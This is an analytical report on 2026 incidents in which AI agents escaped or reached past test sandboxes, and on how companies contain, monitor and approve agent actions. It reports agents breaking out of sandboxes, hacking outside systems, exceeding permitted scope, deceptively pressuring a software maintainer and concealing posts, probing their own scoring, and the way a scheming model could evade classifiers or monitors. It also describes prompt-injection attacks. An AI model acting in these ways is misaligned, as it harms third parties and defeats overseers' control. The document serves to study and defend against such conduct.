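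OpenAI's new rules required high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, with separate network controls on the sandbox and on the cluster around it. They also required monitoring of all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as Sol used tools. OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and it expected staff to pause the work if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. In July the agents had needed almost 13 hours to go from one Hugging Face server to several clusters, so a response within an hour would have interrupted them early. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered, so a company might be tempted to cut monitoring when computing is scarce.

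The rules had their first public test on September 20. An agent learning to search for information in a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI had justified the run with a safety case that assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

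Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes and that a person began looking at the case three minutes later. In July, the alert that led to the agents' discovery came more than eleven days after they had returned to the internet. This is a large improvement, even considering that OpenAI was watching for exactly such an event this time.

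The automatic shutdown, which should have ended the run, did not work either. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported this failure. Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later, although the August rule allowed only 30 minutes. A later review found that the monitors had missed other attempts by the model to use the same route.

OpenAI had said that under its August design for network controls, no single failure would open a path to the internet, but in September a single gap did. OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have stopped the agent. The August protections may not yet have reached this run, or their layers may have shared the gap. In either case, the defences in place were weaker than OpenAI had described.

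OpenAI stopped training, testing and tool-based use of its most capable models until it had checked the repair and attacked the system again itself. It also decided to start new training runs to remove the tendency to misbehave that the model had acquired. This went further than the July 5 repair, which fixed only the software. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

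### Barriers that agents broke and barriers that were missing

Other organisations disclosed incidents in the same months, and news reports often treated them all as escapes. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to this in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. He pointed out that OpenAI's agents had found a way out, whereas Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident and UK AISI had done so on purpose.

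| Case | Barrier to the internet | What happened outside |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | In place, and agents got around it | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, September | In place, with a gap that an agent found | An agent contacted a public chatbot |
| Anthropic, four cases | Intended, but people left the connection open | Models entered real systems and uploaded malicious software |
| Meta | Intended, but a testing error left the connection open | A model exploited a flaw at another company |
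| UK AISI | None, by design | Agents approached real people and misused outside services |

Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* reported that Anthropic's first three cases came from a "misunderstanding" with the outside firm that ran its tests. Models stole login details, uploaded malicious software to real code repositories and scanned the internet for weak systems. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, it judged that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to hide what they did. Routinely checking before each test that the sandbox could not reach the internet might have prevented these cases with little effort. A stronger sandbox would not have prevented them, because people had already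 opened the connection.

Google confirmed in September that its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported that three companies were affected in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

OpenAI disclosed another case in which a model did overcome a barrier. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug*, an internal model had found an improvement on a public test. The user told it to post the result only on the company's messaging system, but the test's rules called for a public submission. The model tried to satisfy both instructions, spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, and posted its code on the internet. Earlier models had given up at such obstacles.

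Of these disclosures, only UK AISI's report gives a rate. Across 122 runs with seven models, the institute found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The institute had enabled internet access, disabled the developers' safety filters, and misconfigured some of the prompts. In some runs, though, agents went outside the permitted scope even when they could have completed the task as intended.

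In the most serious of these runs, Mythos 5 researched the people who maintain a real software project, invented online identities and pressed one maintainer to accept malicious code. When the maintainer challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The maintainer was in much the same position as a gatekeeper, but had no training for the role and no warning that an AI was involved. One refusal is little evidence of how often people would refuse, but this attempt took place outside any experiment on persuasion.

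UK AISI had no monitoring designed for the test, but its general security monitoring detected unusual network traffic. OpenAI dates the discovery to July 28. Martin concluded that the failure all these cases shared was the lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring."

His advice is sound, but the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Successes go unreported, so most public incidents will be ones where monitoring was absent or slow. Published failures would look much the same whether monitoring worked well or hardly any laboratory used it. The September case is better evidence because a monitor was running. It raised the alarm quickly, but it did not stop the run and missed other attempts.

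### From single cases to a failure rate

A single escape disproves a claim that a barrier is secure. Estimating how often barriers fail also requires the number of tests that ended without trouble, which companies do not publish. According to the July figures, about 1,200 agents out of "tens of thousands" used the message board, so the share could be anywhere from about 1% to 12%. Most of those agents used routes that others had found, so they did not act independently.

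Companies also choose most of what the public learns. In early September, outside researchers reported roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had known about the posts and not disclosed them, and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Hugging Face had also announced the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew the cause. Outsiders can find an incident when it leaves traces on their systems, but if agents take over only their developer's computers, as they did at OpenAI on July 19, the developer may be the only one who ever knows.

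A third source of doubt is that testers had often reduced the safeguards. OpenAI said the conditions of the UK AISI tests did not reflect ordinary use. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, similarly told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." A hacking test is indeed a poor guide to how a customer's assistant will behave, but laboratories run such tests on all their strongest models. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told the magazine that OpenAI's procedure was "totally normal" and that what had changed was the models' ability.

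Some of the evidence also falls outside Mitchell's description. The agent that tried to get out on May 8 was filling in a spreadsheet, and the one that reached the internet in September was learning to search. Condon reported a milder example from the summer, when OpenAI's agents were searching US government websites. One group found access keys for government data at the Department of Education, though it collected only public information. Another took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked. These agents had legitimate reasons to be on the web, so a sandbox strict enough to prevent this behaviour would also have stopped them from doing their work.

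## How deployed AI agents are contained, and how much of the internet they get

Early writers on containment did not expect companies to put AI agents on the web. Hot Air's *To avoid doom, humanity must build a prison for dangerous artificial intelligence* (2012) described a typical plan to run the AI in a virtual machine on a computer with no internet access, and to slow the processor or press reset if necessary. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall that sceptics told them nobody would be dumb enough to do anything else. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the idea now seems "rather quaint".

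### From offline AI to browsing agents

In 2021 OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by sending queries to a search engine and following links. OpenAI acknowledged that web access brought new risks during training, because following a link can sometimes change something on the site. In 2023 the company added plug-ins to ChatGPT, including a browser that could fetch pages but not submit anything to them. *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* questioned how long that restriction would last. By 2026 companies were selling agents that run commands, use online accounts and send email.

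People in the boxing debate disagree about why this happened. Yudkowsky and Soares point to commercial pressure, arguing that an AI that can read email and use the web earns more money, so a company that held back would lose to a more reckless one. Others partly blame the debate itself, saying safety researchers argued so persuasively that no box could hold a superintelligence that hardly anyone pressed companies to box weaker systems. Both explanations may be true, but the commercial one fits later events better. Companies adopted sandboxes without much outside pressure once their own products needed them, and still gave agents internet access where customers wanted it.

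Some researchers defended web access, arguing that an AI clever enough to do serious harm online could probably do it offline too, so only drastic restrictions would help. They preferred a weaker model with web access to a stronger one without it, and they expected developers to learn from small early failures. The incidents of 2026 support part of this argument, since OpenAI's agents got online despite a barrier. But Anthropic's models harmed outside systems during tests because people had left a connection open, so keeping systems of that ability offline would have made a difference.

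Companies still apply the old idea of isolation to the code that an agent runs. By default, they disconnect the sandbox running that code from the internet, while the model operates outside the sandbox and exchanges messages with the user.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI contain their agents

Anthropic divides the risk of an agent into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Its engineers write that better training and safeguards have reduced the chance, while wider access keeps increasing the possible damage. If a serious mistake becomes ten times rarer but does ten times as much damage, the expected damage stays the same. The engineers now grant access that they would have refused in 2025, provided something limits the damage, because agents can do the work of a whole team and refusing would mean giving up that work.

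In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to be worth releasing yet. The reasoning is sensible, but the company that gains from giving an agent more access does not bear all of the possible damage. For example, an OpenAI test led to a breach of Hugging Face, which gained nothing from the test.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has the strictest boundary of the company's main products. Most of its users can't understand the commands an agent proposes, so Anthropic doesn't rely on them to approve each one. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine on the user's computer and can access only the folders the user selects. A folder can be read-only, or open to changes but not deletions. Passwords stay in the computer's password store. The virtual machine receives a token that works only for that session, and cancelling the token doesn't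 affect the user's own login.

At first Anthropic ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so no program outside could grant it an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the product didn't work at all. Anthropic therefore moved the program that runs the agent out of the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses that code can reach.

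Anthropic also moved the local connectors, which link the agent to other software on the computer, out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit inside it, and some could not work there. This seems a larger concession, because a connector now runs like any other program the user has installed.

One of the two failures that taught Anthropic the most came in a February 2026 exercise. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code some routine-looking instructions, one of which would send a cloud password to an outsider. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from its own user, so little about them signaled an attack. Blocking access to the password or the outside address would have stopped the theft even when Claude followed the instructions.

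In the other case, outsiders reported that hidden instructions in a file could make Cowork send a user's documents to an attacker's account at Anthropic. The sandbox let the documents through because Cowork has to contact Anthropic to work. Anthropic now forwards only requests that carry the session's own token. The standard virtual machines and sandboxes worked across its products, and the parts that failed were ones Anthropic had written itself.

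Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has similar boundaries. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, when Codex runs on a user's computer, it can write only in the project folder and has no network access by default. It can still search the web, but the results normally come from an index that OpenAI maintains, so Codex is less likely to read malicious instructions on a live page.

When OpenAI's own staff use Codex, it can contact expected sites, is blocked from certain others, and needs approval for any unfamiliar one (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also logs each request and the actions that follow, so that its security team can find out why an agent did something odd. Cowork's customers can retrieve similar logs, but only afterwards.

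The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, recommends the same mixture of defences. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) separates deterministic controls, such as a network rule that always blocks an address, from probabilistic ones, such as a program that tries to recognise attacks and sometimes misses them. It advises developers to combine the two, but to keep some hard limits outside the agent's reasoning, where no text the agent reads can override them. The Forum's members sell such agents, so the brief is better evidence that companies agree on a method than that the method works.

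### Fixing a bug inside a sandbox

Suppose an online shop shows the wrong delivery times to customers abroad, and a developer asks a cloud-based agent to fix the bug. The fix needs a time-zone package that the project does not yet use.

The service first copies the project to an isolated machine. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a fresh virtual machine for each session of Claude Code. The agent can read and change everything in the copy but cannot reach the developer's laptop. Tools and settings that exist only on the laptop are missing until the developer adds them to the project.

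The agent then reads the bug report, which a stranger may have written. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the example of a report containing instructions to run a script that would quietly send information about the project to an outside server. With internet access off, the script can't connect to the server, but the agent also can't open a link to a web page that explains the fault.

The products differ most when the agent needs the new package. Codex's cloud service has full internet access while it prepares the machine, but by default it goes offline before the agent starts. A developer who foresaw the need could have installed the package during preparation. Here the agent discovers the need halfway through, so the installation fails and the developer has to change the settings and try again.

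Users in the forum thread *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies* had this kind of problem. One found that a setup script could install packages. Another tried this but still got errors from one package, and struggled to find the cause because the service offered no interactive terminal.

Claude Code's cloud service would probably install the package straight away, because its default list of approved addresses includes public package registries. GitHub has a similar list for its Copilot agent. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to its proposed change, showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. Kiro's *Internet Access* describes three levels of access for its coding agent: code-hosting services only, those plus common software sources, or the open internet.

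Codex users can switch on a list of 71 approved domains instead of working out which sites a project needs. But the list includes general sites such as GitHub, where almost anyone can publish. Users can also limit the agent to requests that fetch data, which blocks ordinary uploads, but the agent could still download a harmful package.

With the package installed, the agent can run the project's tests repeatedly without asking anyone. But a test that places a real order needs the password for the shop's payment provider. Codex's cloud service removes such secrets before the agent starts. Anthropic tells users not to put secrets in its cloud environments, because every command Claude runs could read them. So the agent has to test against an imitation of the payment service, and the developer has to run the real test.

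Finally, the agent submits its work. On Anthropic's service, a proxy keeps the developer's GitHub credentials outside the virtual machine and lets the agent upload changes only to its current branch, a separate line of development. A person can then read the change before merging it into the shop's main code. This review is easy to neglect, but it is important because merged code runs outside the sandbox with all the access of the shop's own software. Even if the sandbox keeps a malicious package away from the developer's passwords during the repair, the developer could still install that package in the shop later.

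Some traffic also bypasses these limits. GitHub warns that its firewall does not cover connectors or setup steps, and that sophisticated attacks may get past it. Anthropic's connectors bypass the list of approved addresses because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. If the developer had connected the agent to the company's chat service, the agent could use that service even though it was not on the list.

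### Who approves the exceptions

When an agent needs to do something outside its sandbox, a person or another system has to decide whether to allow it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI gave this job to a second AI model. It illustrates this with 10,000 actions by Codex agents inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

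Without automatic review, users would have had to answer 720 requests instead of three. OpenAI estimates that automatic review generally reduces interruptions about 200-fold. The sandbox spared users even more requests, since 93% of the actions never required approval. These figures measure convenience, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a similar count of harmful actions that the sandbox itself prevented.

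People are poor at this job. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Plans may get more attention because they are easier to understand than commands, though they also give people more to disagree with.

Anthropic tested how often users refuse dangerous commands by giving 1,053 paid testers a coding task without telling them what the study was measuring. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In this mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) decides instead of the user.

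Using the testers as well as the classifier would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone, 943 instead of 937.

The study may exaggerate how careless real developers are, because the testers were not protecting their own code and Anthropic wants to sell agents that run for hours without interruption. But the testers also became less careful over a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Low stakes alone cannot explain this decline, since the stakes were equally low throughout. Fatigue or habit probably explains it.

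Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work, and because another model graded the harm.

Frequent requests for permission also lead people to remove the protection. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command that begins with the name of a common programming language, which permits almost anything. A product that requires approval for every step may therefore be less safe than one that rarely requires it but enforces a firm boundary.

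In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for many customers. It had commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded. With no permission checks at all, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's models, so nearly all of the result comes from the models' own resistance rather than auto mode's classifier.

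Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about sandboxing, Claude detected a harmful program in a few of the runs and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Rehberger and Willison concluded that unattended agents need a sandbox with a restricted network and no passwords inside. Anthropic likewise calls the classifier one layer of defence inside a sandbox, and advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

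### Misuse of access the agent already has

A sandbox can stop an agent from reaching an email account, but if the user has connected the account, the sandbox cannot distinguish good messages from bad ones. The Frontier Model Forum describes an email from a stranger that contains hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages and forward them. An agent that follows these instructions uses only the access it needs for its normal work, which is reading the inbox and sending mail.

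A payment account poses the same problem. The connection to the bank is legitimate, and a fraudulent invoice leads to the same kind of transfer as a real one.

Engineers can let an agent use an account without giving it the password. In one arrangement that Willison describes, the sandbox holds a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real password when a request goes to an approved address. A thief who copied everything in the sandbox would not get the password. But the agent can still do whatever the account allows, because the proxy adds the password to harmful requests as well as useful ones.

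The same problem arises without an attacker. Anthropic reports that during a long session, one of its internal agents tried to stop programs on about 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. The agent came close to doing great damage because it already had access to those systems.

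One remedy is to restrict what the agent's accounts can do instead of isolating the computer it runs on. An email agent might read only messages from known senders, or write only to approved recipients. A payment account might have a low spending limit and require a person to confirm anything larger. Each limit makes the agent less useful, since an assistant that can write only to known addresses can't answer a new customer. The Forum suggests granting permissions for a single task and withdrawing them afterwards, but notes that this works poorly for recurring jobs such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day.

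The brief also reports a simpler rule for high-risk uses. An agent is much more dangerous when it combines private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and a way to communicate with the outside. Security practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta", and the rule is that no agent should have all three. The forwarding attack fails if any one is missing. But an email assistant needs all three to do what most people want from it, which is to read strangers' messages, know its user's affairs and write replies.

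The rule may also fail when agents exchange messages. One agent might read untrusted text and pass a summary to a second, which has private data and can send email. Together they have all three capabilities, though neither does alone. Matthew Green, a cryptographer whom Willison quotes, sees a wider danger in the message board that OpenAI's agents set up. He argues that personal agents which share email, chat and documents provide the conditions for a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one machine to the next. The worm could spread without any agent leaving its sandbox, because the messages would travel through channels the agents were allowed to use.

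Memory causes a similar problem. If a hostile instruction gets into notes an agent keeps between sessions, the agent will load it again every session, even in a fresh sandbox. Deleting the notes would remove the instruction, but also everything useful the agent had learned about its user.

### Agents that would hide their intentions

The makers of these products designed them mainly to guard against mistakes and outside attacks. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating OpenAI's automatic reviewer as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for scheming, including reading the model's chain of thought.

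The measured success rates are also averages over actions that the testers chose. In Anthropic's study, the classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands. A hostile agent that could predict which commands the classifier would miss would choose from those, and could succeed far more often than 11% of the time.

Millions of uneventful sessions provide little evidence that these barriers would contain an agent working against its makers. If today's agents never try to do so, the sessions would be uneventful even behind a weak barrier. Everyday use does provide some evidence, because attackers have already turned agents against their users and have searched virtual machines for flaws for many years. Anthropic also designed Cowork's virtual machine on the assumption that Claude might one day misbehave. But an attacker who hides instructions in a web page has to persuade a model that usually resists,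 while a hostile model would need no persuading and would not report the attempt.

A model that wanted to harm its developer might not need to leave the sandbox. It could write a subtle flaw into ordinary work and submit the work for approval without breaking any rule about files, passwords or addresses. Anthropic staff told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode, and automatic review already covers most of the work that Codex's desktop app does inside OpenAI, so both companies rely on their agents for a good deal of their own programming.

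## Whether containment deserves the research effort

Nobody can yet measure how well next year's models will attack the sandboxes then in use, so the debate over whether to do more containment research rests largely on expert judgement. The reliability of that judgement depends on each expert's experience and incentives.

### Who the experts are

Security practitioners have the longest experience. They have isolated hostile programs for decades, and they find out when they are wrong because attackers get in. But they learned mostly from human attackers and ordinary software, and many of them sell the remedies they recommend. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, from August 2026, for example, quotes Snehal Antani and Evan Peña, who each co-founded a company that builds AI agents for security work. The practitioners are also less independent of one another than they look. Ciaran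 Martin, who said that nobody should test without monitoring, and Rob T. Lee, another critic of the AI companies, both hold posts at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, and spoke on the panel that produced its *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*.

Ajeya Cotra of METR has probably seen more of the evidence than any of them, as one of the three outsiders who went through OpenAI's records of the July attack. METR would be well placed to do some of the research she calls for. Yudkowsky and Soares have argued for years that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In September, to mark the first anniversary of their book on the subject, they and Sabien published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), which recounts the year's breakouts.

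Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI is a normal technology whose risks people can manage one at a time, so they too have a thesis to defend. But in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. Those admissions make their remaining optimism somewhat more credible.

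### Whether better models will always get out

Cotra said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that focusing solely on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She argued that a company can harden its sandboxes, but "your agents are going to be much more capable in six months". If those agents have the same motives as the ones in July, they will search as hard as they can for holes.

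After the July agents had the answers, they kept working together and turned to the system that would score them. Cotra was surprised by how obsessively they thought about it. She argues that an agent trying to control how people judge its work always has a reason to keep probing, even after it has the answer. She expects that by about the end of February 2027, agents will be able to set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company, meaning copies that keep running without the staff's knowledge.

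Yudkowsky makes a broader claim about superintelligence, that a sufficiently capable system will find a way around any series of barriers. Cotra's claim is about the next few models, so researchers can get evidence for or against it much sooner.

Supporters of containment reply that defenders have AI too. Whether this helps enough depends on how fast defenders can make escape more expensive and how fast better models make it cheaper. Suppose an agent needs $10,000 of computing to break out of a given sandbox, and better models halve that cost every four months. If engineers double the cost once a year by hardening the sandbox, an escape will cost only $625 after two years. If they double it every four months, it will still cost $10,000. Nobody has measured either rate well enough to know which case is more realistic.

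Defenders have some advantages, since they own the source code, can search it before any agent arrives, and can delete features they don't need. A small program contains a limited number of flaws, so a long search might find nearly all of them. But attackers have to find only one, and every software update may add more. The best tool for finding the flaws a new model would find is that model, but the company has to run it somewhere before it can do the search. The company can use the previous model instead, but that may miss flaws the new one would find.

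Defenders may not be able to use the best AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Two sandbox escapes, one coalition, and 622 patches* describes how, after the July breach, the safety filters on commercial models blocked some of the forensic work, and defenders had to turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AI companies could fix this by giving verified defenders fewer restrictions, though impostors could try to exploit any exception.

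The other reply is that containment gives people more time. A sandbox that will fail in a year is still useful if people spend the year on something that lasts longer, such as better training or a smaller and better-tested barrier. Cotra could accept this, because she objects only to relying on sandboxes alone. The reply is much weaker if the company spends the year building a stronger model and puts it in the same sandbox.

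### Whether known security practice is enough

Many practitioners think the problem needs discipline more than research. Antani told Axios that his team had similar breakouts in 2019, when a prototype left a co-founder's home network through a misconfigured firewall and began scanning other systems. He said the AI companies' alarm was causing a "collective eye roll" among people who knew the field. At Peña's company, an agent in a basic hacking exercise tried to break out of its virtual machine because it reasoned that the answer might be outside. The company responded with clearer rules and more context about the task.

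In October the trade publication CSO Online interviewed half a dozen security professionals. *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written summary of the resulting article, reports that they concluded the companies had failed to apply containment practices that were in textbooks by the 1990s. Lee blamed a containment hole caused by poor configuration and said the agents had not been especially clever. Dan Wallach of the think tank RAND said the Hugging Face break-in "went on for days, and nobody noticed".

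Their case against OpenAI is strong. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, adds to it in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), reporting that when OpenAI rebuilt its package service in early July, it did not fix a flaw in the server's operating system that had been public for weeks. OpenAI could have fixed the flaw without any new research.

But the agents first got out through previously unknown flaws in the package software, and a company can't install a fix that doesn't exist yet. Good configuration may not be enough for virtual machines either. The Trail of Bits tester whom Schneier quotes had expected the model GPT 5.6-Cyber to break out, and wrote that how often and how it succeeded "removed all doubt". Even a harmless feature such as a display gave it more to attack. Some of the most dismissive remarks also came early. Thomas Ptacek, a security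 researcher quoted by Willison (2026), thought a freely available 2025 model could have managed this kind of escape, but he said so by July 22, a day after the first disclosure and five weeks before OpenAI's technical report.

Practitioners can answer that their textbooks already account for unknown flaws by recommending several layers, few shared services and constant monitoring. Robert Costello of the technology company Merlin Group told Axios that he would expect the leading developers to set the standard for systems that "assume human error". Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Unlike the practitioners, however, they think companies will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest in better methods now.

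Some new work is needed because agents differ from human employees, the comparison practitioners favour. Antani and Peña advise companies to treat an agent as an insider threat, like an employee who might misuse legitimate access, by limiting its permissions and recording everything it does. Amanda Walker of Google made the same comparison at a software conference in November, but added that agents act at machine speed, according to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026). A weekly review might catch an employee slowly copying files, but it would have been useless against the July agents, which needed only hours. Employees also fear dismissal and prosecution, and few companies have tens of thousands of employees working on the same problem at once.

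People who describe the incidents also benefit from how they describe them. OpenAI first called the July breach "an unprecedented cyber incident", which flatters a company selling powerful models more than admitting that a server was poorly monitored. It later called the behaviour misaligned, a word Google declined to use for its own case. Practitioners who call the same events routine are describing a problem that their firms can charge to solve. The Institute for Security and Technology's panel listed slow patching among the possible weak links, and one of its members is chief technology officer of a company that sells patching software.

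The best example for the practitioners may be Mistral, a French developer that noticed its new model trying to operate outside its environment during testing and cut it off. Wallach contrasted this with OpenAI. This is a single, self-reported case, but it suggests that ordinary attentiveness can stop such an attempt.

### Whether containment takes effort away from alignment

Few people understand advanced AI models well, and working on sandboxes leaves them less time for alignment. Critics think their time is better spent on alignment because it would remove an agent's motive for escaping, whereas a sandbox leaves the motive in place and has to contain each new model that has it. Some alignment researchers grant that a sandbox could, in principle, make a misaligned system safe, but they think this would work in so few cases that alignment is very nearly required for safety.

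No public figures seem to separate spending or staff on containment from those on alignment, so nobody can say how much containment diverts from alignment. The categories also overlap, since an engineer who builds a secure environment for studying deceptive models could count as either. Anthropic's engineers say they put most of their effort into containment, but they build products, and many would probably not be doing alignment research otherwise.

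Several security writers think, by contrast, that containment has been neglected. In *AI safety vs security*, Alderson suggests that the escapes reveal something about the AI companies' security philosophy. He had been writing about the dangers of sandboxing agents since January, but he expected ordinary users to configure sandboxes badly and was surprised by escapes at the leading laboratories. The experts in CSO Online's article complained that these companies treat security as a branch of AI safety, where they consider themselves the authorities, and so ignore people who have built sandboxes for decades. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* calls for safety engineering, including isolation and permissions, to get as much attention as model development.

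The main reply to the critics is that alignment research needs a safe place to happen. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* considers a developer training a model that might become generally intelligent, who can't be sure the alignment training is working. It proposes doing that training inside a box, using a procedure inspired by Yampolskiy's work, and treats making the box more secure as one of the ways to lower the risk. Without a box, the developer would have to rely on the training before knowing whether it had worked.

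The events at OpenAI make this argument stronger than it was as a thought experiment. A leaky sandbox can make alignment worse, because a model that gets a high score in training by getting past a barrier may learn to look for more gaps. A sealed environment would have prevented the model from learning this, which would have helped alignment even if the model never tried to harm anyone.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect a little more investment to do more good in AI control than in alignment, because companies have left known control techniques unused. AI control is their term for securing agents, and containment is a large part of it. Their argument seems right for the next few years, but it supports adoption more than research. Only one of the three investments they recommend is research on better control methods. The other two are turning existing research into usable tools and changing organisations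 so that staff use them.

Once companies have adopted the easy containment measures, each further improvement will take more effort, and the comparison with alignment research may change. This argument also offers little guidance on what to do with a model that can defeat all the known techniques.

### What one careful developer can achieve

A company that contains its models well protects the world only from its own models. Axios reports that agents from Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of Kimi K3, have also broken out. That brings the number of developers with a disclosed breakout, test accident or attempted escape in 2026 to at least six. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also run it without a sandbox.

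Caution also reduces how much work a company can do on a given budget. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing a job needs, as OpenAI estimated, a company that monitored everything would get about 17% less done than a rival with the same budget that monitored nothing. The company might accept this for a while after a public embarrassment, but the pressure to cut back on monitoring would return with the next competing product.

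Cotra proposes "rules of the road" that companies agree on and somebody enforces uniformly. A rule that applied to every developer would remove most of the competitive penalty. She also wants companies, researchers and governments to create minimum standards, and a new science of training models that are not motivated to cheat on tests. Kapoor and Narayanan would make companies legally liable for what their agents do. Companies could then choose their own precautions, but they would pay when those precautions failed, rather than outsiders such as Hugging Face.

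Regulators can verify containment more easily than alignment. An inspector can check whether a sandbox has a route to the internet, whether a monitor is running and how quickly staff can stop a test, but has no comparable way to check whether a model is aligned. A regulator who could require only one of the two would therefore have a good reason to choose containment, even if alignment mattered more in the end.

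So far, the common standards are mostly advice. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on agents sets out shared practices, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to follow them. Under current disclosure laws, a regulator might not learn of a breach like the one at Hugging Face. Rules for developers would also do little about a criminal running a downloaded model.

For those cases, some researchers propose protecting whatever an AI might attack. Power grids, laboratories and weapons would get stronger isolation, and several people would have to agree before anyone could use the most dangerous equipment. This would help against any developer's AI and against people misusing one. But it would take years, and spies have already got malicious software across air gaps. It looks unrealistic as a substitute for careful developers, but much of it would be worth doing anyway because human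 attackers want the same targets.

### Whether sandboxes give false confidence

A barrier can increase risk if people take more chances behind it. Evaluators switch off a model's safeguards because they believe the sandbox will hold, and they may decide for the same reason that the model doesn't need monitoring. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told Axios that when safety testing depends entirely on the test environment, "the environment itself becomes the vulnerability, not the model".

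Anthropic's accidents fit this description. The company told its models that they had no internet access and apparently believed it, so for about three months its staff were as confident as they would have been with a real barrier in place. The first case occurred in April, but Anthropic found it only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review of 141,006 test runs. Willison, citing the company's report, noted that six of those runs had reached real organisations' systems.

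deepy, in *deepy's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a more uncomfortable possibility. The post suggests stronger sandboxes and then warns that they might raise the risk of catastrophe in the longer run. OpenAI's pause seemed likely to last only until security improved, without waiting for better alignment. If so, good engineers would be helping the company return sooner to building models that it could not align. The visible failures of 2026 did fairly little damage and gave everyone a warning, and a better sandbox might have hidden the same tendencies until a model was strong enough to do serious harm.

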